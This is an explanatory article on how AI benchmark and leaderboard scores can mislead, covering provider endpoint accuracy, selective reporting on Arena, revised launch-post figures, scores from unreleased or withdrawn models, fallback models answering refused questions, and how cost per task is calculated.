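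These results are consistent with those from ARC-AGI-3. Coding harnesses are mostly built to let a model keep track of its work, read files and run programs, so switching between them may remove little that the model needs. The Standard harness, by contrast, removed Astra's reasoning after every move in games where the whole task was to learn from earlier moves. A buyer choosing between established coding tools should probably expect a modest difference in success and check the cost carefully. Readers should be much more suspicious of a test that leaves out a feature the model normally relies on.

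### The same open model from different companies

Many companies may sell access to the same open-weights model, and the copy a customer buys may not match the model's leaderboard score. In August 2025, Willison listed Artificial Analysis results for one open model at a range of providers. The model scored 93.3% at several of them, 83.3% at Amazon, 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at a company that sells a heavily compressed version.

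Artificial Analysis (2026) turned this kind of check into its Endpoint Accuracy Index in August 2026. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. The evaluator first runs the official model on its own hardware, with the settings that the developer recommends, to get a reference score. It then gives each endpoint the same three tests:

- 500 tasks in which the model has to call software tools correctly
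- 250 hard exam questions
- 25 questions about long documents

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* gives the calculation. Each result becomes a percentage of the reference result, and the three percentages count equally:

endpoint accuracy = (tools ÷ reference + exam ÷ reference + documents ÷ reference) ÷ 3

On the tool test, some endpoints for gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, which is 59% of the reference score of 37%. If such an endpoint matched the reference on the other two tests, its total would be (59 + 100 + 100) ÷ 3, or about 86%. That total might be acceptable to a customer who wants the model for chat, but the 59% is the relevant number for one building an agent that calls tools constantly.

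Artificial Analysis treats an endpoint as matching the reference if the 95% confidence interval for its result includes 100%. The interval allows for variation in both the reference runs and the endpoint's runs.

The causes of low scores differed between models. Some providers of GLM-5.2 limited output so tightly that the model was cut off before it finished reasoning, and the worst endpoints got half the reference score or less on the exam questions. With gpt-oss-120b, a major problem was how providers read and formatted the model's tool calls. Providers may also quantize a model, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory and money. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, matched the reference score.

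The lowest-scoring endpoints for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many output tokens as the reference. A customer could easily mistake that for efficiency, since shorter answers cost less. The results were also measured on particular dates, and a provider can change its setup the following week.

### A ranking of models and harnesses together

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* states that each row in the ranking is "an agent variant, not a model", meaning a model in a particular harness with particular settings.

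Version 2.1 of the Coding Agent Index, launched in November 2026, is a plain average of three benchmarks, with three attempts at each task. Two of them, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, also count towards the Intelligence Index, though the Coding Agent Index uses a newer edition of Terminal-Bench with corrected grading. The third, SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, has 124 questions about how a codebase works.

An attempt scores zero if it runs out of time or if a safety refusal ends it. Refusals matter here because some tasks involve finding and exploiting security flaws. Artificial Analysis publishes the share of attempts blocked by refusals, so readers can calculate the most that refusals could have lowered a score. If 2% of attempts were blocked, the agent lost at most two points.

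When a model refuses a task, some harnesses hand the task to another model, often a weaker one. The index scores the finished work like any other attempt. A score listed under one model's name can therefore include a second model's work, which is reasonable in a ranking of products but not of models.

This design suits a developer choosing a complete coding tool but is less suitable for explaining why one tool wins. In September, Astra scored 67 in Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 led with 70, according to TNW. Fable's three-point lead could have come from the model, the harness or both.

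Separating the model's effect on the score from the harness's requires running one model in several harnesses. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*, the Spanish edition of an earlier version of the ranking, included a chart comparing Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Cursor CLI and OpenCode. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page lists a new comparison as "coming soon". It will use GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, both at maximum effort. Each harness will run with its default settings or with settings published by its developer or GLM's developer, so the results should be close to what a customer gets after installing the tool.

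## Selective reporting of scores

Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding others because of how they came out. A developer can run a model in several harnesses, at several effort levels or in several unfinished versions, then publish only the highest score. Even if every published score is correct, the selection makes the model look better than it is.

Suppose a model's true score on a benchmark is 64%. Its developer is reporting selectively if it runs the test three times, gets 61%, 64% and 67%, and announces only the 67%. If the developer had run the test once and got 67%, the extra three points would be ordinary noise, which lowers scores as often as it raises them. Announcing 72%, which no run produced, would be fabrication. Training the model on the test questions is a separate problem because it raises the score on every run. An outside evaluator can expose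 selective reporting or fabrication by repeating the test enough times, but will get the same inflated score from a model trained on the questions.

### How choosing the best score inflates it

Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants of a model to a leaderboard, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. About one rating in 44 comes out more than two standard errors too high, so a batch of 27 has a 46% chance of containing at least one. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings is 2.0 standard errors above the truth, or 20 points. (This assumes that the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped.)

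| Equally good variants | Average excess of the highest rating | With an error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard errors | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few variants. The first five inflate the score by 12 points, while going from 27 to 50 adds only about two.

If a model's rating is 20 points too high, its predicted win rate against an equally good rival is 53% instead of 50%. Few users would notice the difference, but it can move the model up several places where ratings are close together. More votes reduce the error. Against evenly matched opponents and without ties, the error is about 10 points with 1,200 votes per variant and about 6 points with 3,000. With 3,000 votes each, the highest-rated of 27 variants is rated about 13 points too high.

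Real variants usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is deserved. If "spread" is the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings, the share of the lead that is due to luck is:

luck = error² ÷ (error² + spread²)

For 27 variants and an error of 10 points, this gives:

| True spread | Winner's lead over the average variant | Real | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
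| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

The more the variants differ, the less the winning rating overstates the winner's quality. If the company releases the winner, its customers also get a better model, at least by that leaderboard's standards, though the variant voters liked best may not make the fewest mistakes when preparing a tax return.

### Private testing on Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena was giving a few large companies this advantage. They analysed about 2 million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena removes unreleased models from the data it publishes, so the team also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. The team counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and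 March 2025. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images.

These counts are estimates, because models can be wrong about who made them. The period also included the run-up to Meta's Llama 4 launch, which makes Meta look unusual beside companies that launched at other times. A bigger limitation is that the team never saw the ratings of Meta's 27 variants. It couldn't establish how much Meta gained from testing them, or whether the company released the one with the highest rating. (The Llama 4 version that Arena first listed was customised to appeal to people, according to a statement from Arena quoted by Willison (2025), which is a separate problem.)

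Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. In one experiment, they submitted the same small Cohere model twice under different names. It got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. Each extended about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable. But a company that could keep only the higher rating would gain several places on the leaderboard from noise alone.

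The team also submitted two versions of a larger model, both final candidates for release. Their scores were 38 points apart, with nine other models ranked between them. A gap that large probably reflects, at least in part, a real difference between the versions.

The size of the gain a company could make this way is less certain. The study gives it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation behind these figures mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that finding the better model is "part of a benchmark's job". Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple calculation above gives about 14.

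Arena is probably right about how much luck contributes. Reporting the best of 20 variants would add 50 points only if their measured ratings had a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, noise alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

The contest is still unfair to a rival that submits one model and gets neither kind of gain. Arena says it lets any provider test as many variants as Arena's systems can handle. It also says that this policy has been public since March 2024 and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew about the option. Even if everyone had known, few universities could have afforded to train 27 variants.

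Arena also pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected that this leaves out the main problem, which is that a company can test dozens of models and quietly withdraw the ones it doesn't release. Companies still have an incentive to game the leaderboard, and the public never learns how the withdrawn models scored.

### Who gets the votes

Testing on Arena also gives a company data, because it can see the requests that users send to its models. Cohere received 5.9% of the prompts when it had one variant on the site and 19.4% when it had three. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. Together, 83 open-weights models had received 29.7%, and 41 fully open ones another 8.9%.

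Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the total and that the study had counted only 8.8%. The disagreement is smaller than these figures suggest, because the study's two shares for open models add up to 38.6%. Arena also said it shows the best models more often to improve the site for users. It reweights the votes when it calculates ratings, which should keep the uneven exposure from distorting them, but reweighting doesn't correct the uneven access to data.

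To find out what such data is worth, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of the training examples that came from Arena. It tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with an AI judge comparing their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
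| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. The training apparently taught the model to do well on Arena-style requests without making it more knowledgeable. The study reports a relative gain of 112% in win rate, but most of that came from the first 30% of Arena data in the training mix. Any developer can train on Arena's public conversations, so the later step from 42.7% to 49.9% may better reflect the advantage of having more data than a rival.

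Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes and doesn't show what would happen on Arena. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings closely match Arena's, with a correlation of 98.6%. That match may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. However, live requests do repeat, and in the sample that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

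The study also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The share was only somewhat higher for open models (88–89%) than for proprietary ones (80%). Retirement can still distort a ranking if users' requests change afterwards, because a retired model's rating depends on the older requests.

### What Arena changed

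In its reply, Arena promised that when a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, are broader and cover every model tested anonymously before release, but they keep the score preliminary until there are "enough" fresh votes, without specifying a number.

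Fresh votes contain no selection bias, but if the old votes still count towards the rating, the fresh ones only reduce the inflation. After 3,000 test votes and 2,000 fresh ones, 60% of the original inflation would remain. That would be about 7 points if the inflation started at 11, Arena's own figure, and reducing it to about 1 would take 27,000 fresh votes in total. Discarding the votes from before the release would be simpler, and Arena has shown that it can restrict votes by date. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards in July 2026 using only votes from 1 July onwards, though it didn't say why.

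Arena now keeps public lists of retired models and changes to its methods. It has not adopted the study's two main recommendations, to publish the result of every private test and to limit how many variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. Companies can still test as many variants as Arena has room for, and the results remain private.

Arena has also become less specific about sharing data. In an older version of its rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that outsiders could reproduce it. In the rules dated April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it promises only "a fraction of the data".

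### What developers put in launch tables

Companies have more freedom in their own announcements than on Arena, because they also choose the tests. Suppose a company compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, and the standard error of each difference is 3 points. If it publishes only the five comparisons that favor its model most, they will show an average lead of 3.6 points.

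In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined the announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 63% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. Even the most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

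This makes models hard to compare, but it doesn't show that developers hid bad results. The data include models that generate images, audio and video, which need different tests. The researchers also left out model cards, longer technical documents that may contain some of the missing scores.

The number of tests that developers had helped to create is more suggestive. In 36 cases, at least one developer had evaluated its own model on a benchmark it had wholly or partly built, and OpenAI highlighted 10 of its own. A company may need a new test for a new ability, but building the test also lets it decide what counts as success. Developers also labelled tests inconsistently. They presented LiveCodeBench, a coding test, as a measure of coding only 54% of the time, and xAI at one point used it to illustrate "cost-efficient intelligence".

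Readers usually can't tell why a score is missing. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, published no score on GPQA Diamond. They may never have run the test, or may have run it and withheld the result.

Developers can also choose which effort setting's score to report. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra contained the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but the published post gave 99.9%. With the same harness, ARC Prize got 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI may therefore have replaced the score from the highest setting with the highest score from any setting.

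### Figures that changed after publication

OpenAI first published the Astra post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, then withdrew it and put it back later that afternoon. Forlini, a reporter at *Fortune*, compared archived copies and found changes to the figures for five benchmarks:

| Benchmark and model | First version | Edited version | Later changed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
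| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | – |
| Coding, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | – |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | – |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | – |

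OpenAI said most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. It said the post's withdrawal had nothing to do with the benchmarks. It was also considering changing Sol's ExploitBench score back to 5.5%, because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

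Of the eight initial changes, four improved Astra's position against the other models and four weakened it, so the edits don't look like a simple attempt to flatter Astra. But the two most striking changes, the halved hallucination rate and the drop of nearly 10 points for Fable in mathematics, both helped Astra. OpenAI later completely reversed the change to the hallucination rate, but only partly reversed the change to Fable's score.

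Noise could plausibly explain some of these changes, but readers can't check whether it does. Two runs of the same model could easily give hallucination rates of 4.2% and 2% on a test with 200 questions, but that would be unlikely with 1,000. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document for Astra didn't give the number of questions. They also said that companies can rerun tests very quickly under different conditions, which helps their marketing.

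Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less surprised. He said the model version, settings and grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to explain what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. A dated note beside each figure would have answered most of the questions about the Astra post.

### When outsiders check the scores

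If developers routinely published lucky runs, independent evaluators should get lower scores. Epoch AI checked this on GPQA Diamond, using one leading model from each of eight developers, all released between 2023 and 2025:

| Model | Reported | Epoch AI's result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
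| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement was rare. This is good evidence against fabrication or large-scale cherry-picking of runs on this test.

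Epoch AI's comparison of developers' scores with its own is weaker evidence against small exaggerations than against large ones. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. If developers' scores were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time. Small exaggerations are also harder to detect because Epoch AI's error margins of 2 to 3 points include uncertainty about the choice of questions, even though both sides used the same questions.

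The check covers only one model per developer, so it leaves out cases such as the Claude 3.5 Sonnet version whose reported score was 10 points higher than Epoch AI's. It also can't detect whether developers chose which benchmarks to report, because every score in a launch table could pass even if the developer left out the 15 benchmarks on which the model did worst.

### What "independent" covers

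Arena is the clearest example of an independent evaluator that takes money from the companies whose models it tests. It launched AI Evaluations, a paid service for businesses and AI developers, in September 2025. The service's annualised revenue was $30 million by December and had more than tripled by June 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so these figures are extrapolated from current sales and are not guaranteed income.

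There is no evidence that Arena's paying customers get better ratings. Selling better ratings directly would be hard, because voters don't know which models they are judging and the ranking code is public. Once Arena starts testing a public model, its rules also prevent it from stopping the test or withholding the score.

Commercial pressure is more likely to affect the rules. Unlimited private testing is useful to developers, and the study's proposals would make it less attractive to them. Arena allowed private testing before it had this service to sell, so the revenue doesn't explain why the rule was introduced, though it does give Arena a reason to keep it.

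Changes in method can also raise the question of whether a leaderboard favors its potential customers. In September 2026, Arena revised its steerability score, which had measured how well a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. The new version also gives credit for getting things right the first time. Arena acknowledged that the newest frontier models needed fewer corrections and that the old score had missed this advantage. The change helps companies that might buy Arena's services, but it is also sensible, because a model shouldn't be at a disadvantage for making fewer mistakes. Arena explained the reason publicly and promised to publish recalculated scores for earlier results.

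Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis have both worked with Google DeepMind, whose models they rank. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluators" for organisations that hide some or all of the evaluation process. The term covers both vote-based leaderboards and those with private test sets. The more an evaluator hides, the harder it is for outsiders to check whether its ties to developers have affected its results.

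Early access is valuable to evaluators even when no payment is involved. Developers decide which evaluators can test a model before launch, and those evaluators can publish on the first day, when public interest is highest. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on Arena under the codename "summit" before releasing it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). An evaluator that publishes unflattering results might worry about losing such access, though this is a possible incentive, not a documented case.

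Arena's rules also address the risk that a developer will submit one model early and release another. A developer that wants its score on the leaderboard at launch, before the official public release, must confirm in writing that the submitted and public models are identical. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can test the public version.

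## Scores from models or settings that users cannot get

A score can be accurate and still mislead buyers if they can't use the model or setting that earned it. There are at least five versions of this problem:

| What the score measured | Example | Published score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version the developer never released | Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick on Arena, April 2025 | 1417, second place | The released version ranked below several older models |
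| A preview that differed from the release | OpenAI's o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | 76% | 53% for the released o3 at medium effort |
| A model the developer later withdrew | Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, June 2026 | 60 | 56 for the best model still available |
| A setting not on sale | GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal ExploitBench, September 2026 | 11.5% | 5.5% in the first and later versions of the post |
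| Two models working together | Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, June 2026 | 93% | 56% if only Fable's own answers count |

The last row is a little different, because customers could get the 93%. They just couldn't get it from Fable 5 alone.

### The Llama 4 version that Meta kept

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it promoted the Maverick model with an Arena rating of 1417. The announcement, which Willison quoted, attributed that rating to "an experimental chat version". Meta released the weights of a different version.

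The experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Arena then released more than 2,000 comparisons involving this version, and The Decoder (2025) found that its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version wrote more plainly. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that when Arena scored the released version, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

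Meta had labelled the entry experimental and told reporters that it tests many versions, which fits the 27 private variants that Singh and colleagues counted before the launch. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that Arena didn't specifically forbid customised models. But a year earlier, LMSYS (2024), the group behind Arena, had limited listing on the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use through open weights, an API or a public service. The experimental Maverick apparently met none of those conditions, so Arena shares the blame for listing it.

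Meta denied that it had artificially boosted its scores. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

### The o3 preview

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test on which GPT-4o had scored 5%. The preview scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

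OpenAI confirmed that the preview and the released version were different models. It had tuned the released model for chat and other products, added image input, and offered less computation per question than the preview had used. It had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, but hadn't trained the released model on them directly.

The fall from 76% to 53% may exaggerate the difference. ARC Prize also tried the released o3 at high effort, but the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, about 30 of them correctly. ARC Prize kept that result off the leaderboard because the tasks the model finished first tended to be easier. A complete high-effort run could have scored well above 53%.

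A model that isn't on sale also has no list price, so ARC Prize had to use the prices of other OpenAI models, and it has changed which model's price it uses. At $80 per million tokens, the run that scored 75.7% cost $2,680. One row of the same table still implies a price of about $600 per million, which would put the run's cost at about $20,000, twice the limit for the leaderboard on which it ranked first.

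### A leader that went off sale

Claude Fable 5 was available when it first topped the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it before launch and gave it 64.9 on 9 June 2026. A week later, it scored 60 on version 4.1 of the index, four points ahead of the next model, but by then Anthropic had suspended access. Artificial Analysis kept Fable 5 in first place, described it as "currently unavailable", and named Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56, as the most intelligent model that people could use.

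That was a good way to handle it, because the test result was still valid and the announcement gave buyers the number they needed. Anyone who saw only the top of the ranking would have overestimated what was on sale by four points. Anthropic later restored access.

### When a second model answers

Fable 5's score also came partly from Opus 4.8's answers. Anthropic had put classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request, in front of Fable. They flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, meaning attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead of Fable. API customers got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

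How often fallbacks happened depended on the work. Anthropic reported them in fewer than 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis recorded them in about 8% of tasks across the index, 9% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, and only 2% of the office tasks in GDPval-AA (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

If f is the share of tasks that fall back, the score is a mixture:

score = (1 − f) × Fable's success rate on the tasks it answers + f × Opus's success rate on the rest

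On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable scored 53% with Opus as a fallback that took over 9% of the questions. Opus alone scored about 46%. If Opus got the same share of the questions it took over right, it supplied about 4 of the 53 points. Without the fallback, Fable would then have scored about 49%, which is still higher than Opus.

The fallback matters much more on some science tests. Vals AI, another independent evaluator, published Fable's results both with the fallback answers and with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, Fable scored 93.2% with the fallback, ranking second, and 55.6% without it, ranking 94th. Opus therefore supplied 37.6 of the 93.2 points. Fable's score on Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.1% with the fallback to 74.9% without it.

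The first GPQA score measures what customers get with the fallback on, and the second, 55.6%, measures what they get with it off. The second score is a poor measure of how much science Fable knows, because Fable must have been right on at least 89% of the questions it was allowed to answer. Testing the model without the classifiers would have measured its ability better, but Anthropic offered that version, Claude Mythos 5, only to selected partners, so independent evaluators couldn't test it.

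The fallback can also make comparisons between companies uneven, because a developer that supplies one gets a second chance at blocked questions. Under the current Artificial Analysis methodology, a question that every available API blocks may lower a model's score. Artificial Analysis considers this effect immaterial, which is plausible for models that seldom refuse.

The service can change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false alarms, so June's fallback rates may no longer apply. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that by September, Fable 5.1 could fall back to either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, and that these two models together produced about 4% of the output tokens on the index. That figure isn't comparable with June's 8%, which was a share of tasks.

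Anthropic also required customers to let it keep Fable 5's prompts and answers for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms because they would have exposed its private tasks. Fable 5 therefore had no verified score, although people could buy it.

### Settings that customers couldn't buy

OpenAI at first attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.5% on its internal version of ExploitBench to a reasoning level it didn't sell. A later version of its launch post shows 5.5% again, with a footnote in which OpenAI attributes the low score to the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which customers using Sol at max effort wouldn't face. Both explanations could be correct, in which case customers would get a score between 5.5% and 11.5%.

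The benchmark has only 20 security flaws, so Sol's two scores amount to averages of 1.1 and 2.3 successful exploits. Astra scored 39%, or 7.8 exploits. Its lead is large either way, but its score is seven times Sol's lower score and about three times the higher one.

OpenAI ran the standard ExploitBench cybersecurity test on Astra without the safeguards used in its products, and Astra scored 100%. Ordinary customers couldn't reproduce this result because the released version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. The score is still useful for assessing how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed.

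In the same launch tables, the Fable column mixes scores from different Anthropic products. On HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 answered whenever Fable 5.1 refused. On ExploitGym, the score listed for Fable 5.1 came from Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. OpenAI left Fable out of three other science tests because it refused most of the questions. The footnotes disclose all this.

### Why public models are a poor guide to who leads in research

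Leaving unavailable models out of a ranking protects buyers but understates how capable laboratories' best models are. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The public could not use a model of that class until Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so for about two months a ranking of public models would have left out Anthropic's strongest known system.

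The o3 preview was a misleading guide to the coming product but good evidence of how the technology would progress. By September 2026, OpenAI listed a score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, well above the score from the preview's most expensive run.

Companies also wait for different lengths of time before releasing a model. Nearly four months passed between the o3 preview's results and the release of o3. At Epoch AI's estimated pace of 14 index points a year, that delay corresponds to about 4.5 points, more than five times the gap between the top two models on its index on 1 September. A laboratory that leads in research could trail on the public chart because it spent longer on safety testing or had too few computers to serve customers.

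Adding every known internal result wouldn't fully solve this, because companies choose which unreleased models to talk about. A company that doesn't disclose its results would look weaker than it is. Each company's highest known score is at best a lower limit on what its best model can score.

### How evaluators label and exclude entries

Artificial Analysis mostly labels scores from models or settings that users cannot get. Its trends page charts each laboratory's highest index score and has a label for models with "No publicly available API". Some of its other charts show only the highest-scoring effort level. Its entry names can be very specific, such as "Claude Fable 5.1 (Xhigh, Default Fallback)", but people who repeat the score tend to shorten the name.

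A model's page may show an estimate instead of a tested index score until the evaluation is done, and Raschka copies the estimate into his gallery when it is the only figure available. An estimate may be better than a blank, but it should be labeled as one wherever it appears and should not be used to settle a close comparison.

Arena (also called LMArena) says it ranks only public models so that the community can try them and verify the results. Its April 2026 rules required models to be generally available to the public. Its current rules require availability to the global public, so a service limited to one country wouldn't qualify. A developer can get a preliminary score listed before the full release if it publicly commits to releasing the model within two weeks. The April rules also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation,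 but the current rules no longer mention this.

If a developer withdraws access to a model within 30 days of launch, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. That may be why Arena recalculated Fable 5's scores from votes cast since 1 July.

These rules are stricter than the one in force when Arena listed the experimental Maverick, but that rule should already have kept it out.

### Separate lists for "available" and "highest known"

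The simplest improvement would be to publish two lists. The default list would contain only models and settings that customers can use, with the date the evaluator last checked access. Fable 5 would have left this list in June and returned when Anthropic restored access. The other list would show the highest known scores, including those from previews and restricted models, along with who ran each test.

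A "highest known" list could become free advertising for models that nobody can check. Limiting it to results from independent evaluators would reduce that risk. The o3 preview would qualify because ARC Prize tested it. Mythos 5 would not, so the list would understate how capable Anthropic's models were. A reasonable compromise is to show developers' own figures beside the list without ranking them.

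Availability can also be partial. Astra went to a limited set of organisations first and to other customers over the following days. Mythos 5 was available to approved security partners, so leaving it out would have been a mistake for them. A column stating who can use each model would let readers filter the list for themselves. Charts of score against cost should draw the Pareto frontier from the available models only, because a model that nobody can buy could otherwise remove a good option from it.

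## How cost per task is calculated

Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task from the number of tokens a model used on the index's tests, the prices of those tokens and the weight of each test in the index. The figure can therefore rise even when prices don't, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, whose cost per task nearly quadrupled in the autumn of 2026.

### Three prices that aren't a cost per task

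The list price does not reflect how many tokens a task takes. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same list price, $10 for input and $50 for output, but Fable produced far more output tokens per task.

A blended price combines the rates for cached input, fresh input and output into one number. Artificial Analysis assumes seven parts cached input, two parts fresh input and one part output. For Claude Fable 5, which had a cached rate of $1, that gives:

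blended price = 0.7 × $1 + 0.2 × $10 + 0.1 × $50 = $7.70 per million tokens

Astra had the same three rates, so its blended price was also $7.70. Fable 5.1 had a cached rate of $0.25, which made its blended price $7.18. That was slightly lower than Astra's, although Fable 5.1 cost 2.3 times as much per task.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed token mix. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Claude Fable 5*, the Portuguese edition of its page on the model, gives the $7.70 figure but uses a different mix to sort models into price classes, with three input tokens for every output token. With that mix, the model would cost $20 per million tokens.

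Neither mix is close to the workloads below, both at Astra's prices:

- An agent task with 1 million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 10,000 output tokens costs $2.40, or about $2.38 per million tokens. (This is roughly the 100-to-1 ratio of input to output in Fable 5.2's test runs.)
- An exam question with 500 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs about $1.01, or $49 per million tokens.

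The blended price is three times too high for the first and six times too low for the second.

The third measure is the cost of running a whole set of tests. When Fable 5 came out in June, The Decoder put a full run of the index at $9,940 for Fable and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8. This total is useful to anyone who wants to repeat the tests, but adding 1,000 exam questions would raise it without making any task more expensive. A week later, Artificial Analysis began to include the discount on cached input, so later totals may not be comparable with these.

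Run costs are better suited to tracking one benchmark over time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI to compile current and historical costs of running benchmarks. Its purpose was to correct for the use of more expensive models, which accounted for much of the progress on advanced benchmarks.

### From one benchmark to an average

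The cost of a single benchmark is straightforward:

cost per task = (fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + cache writes × their price + output × its price) ÷ number of tasks
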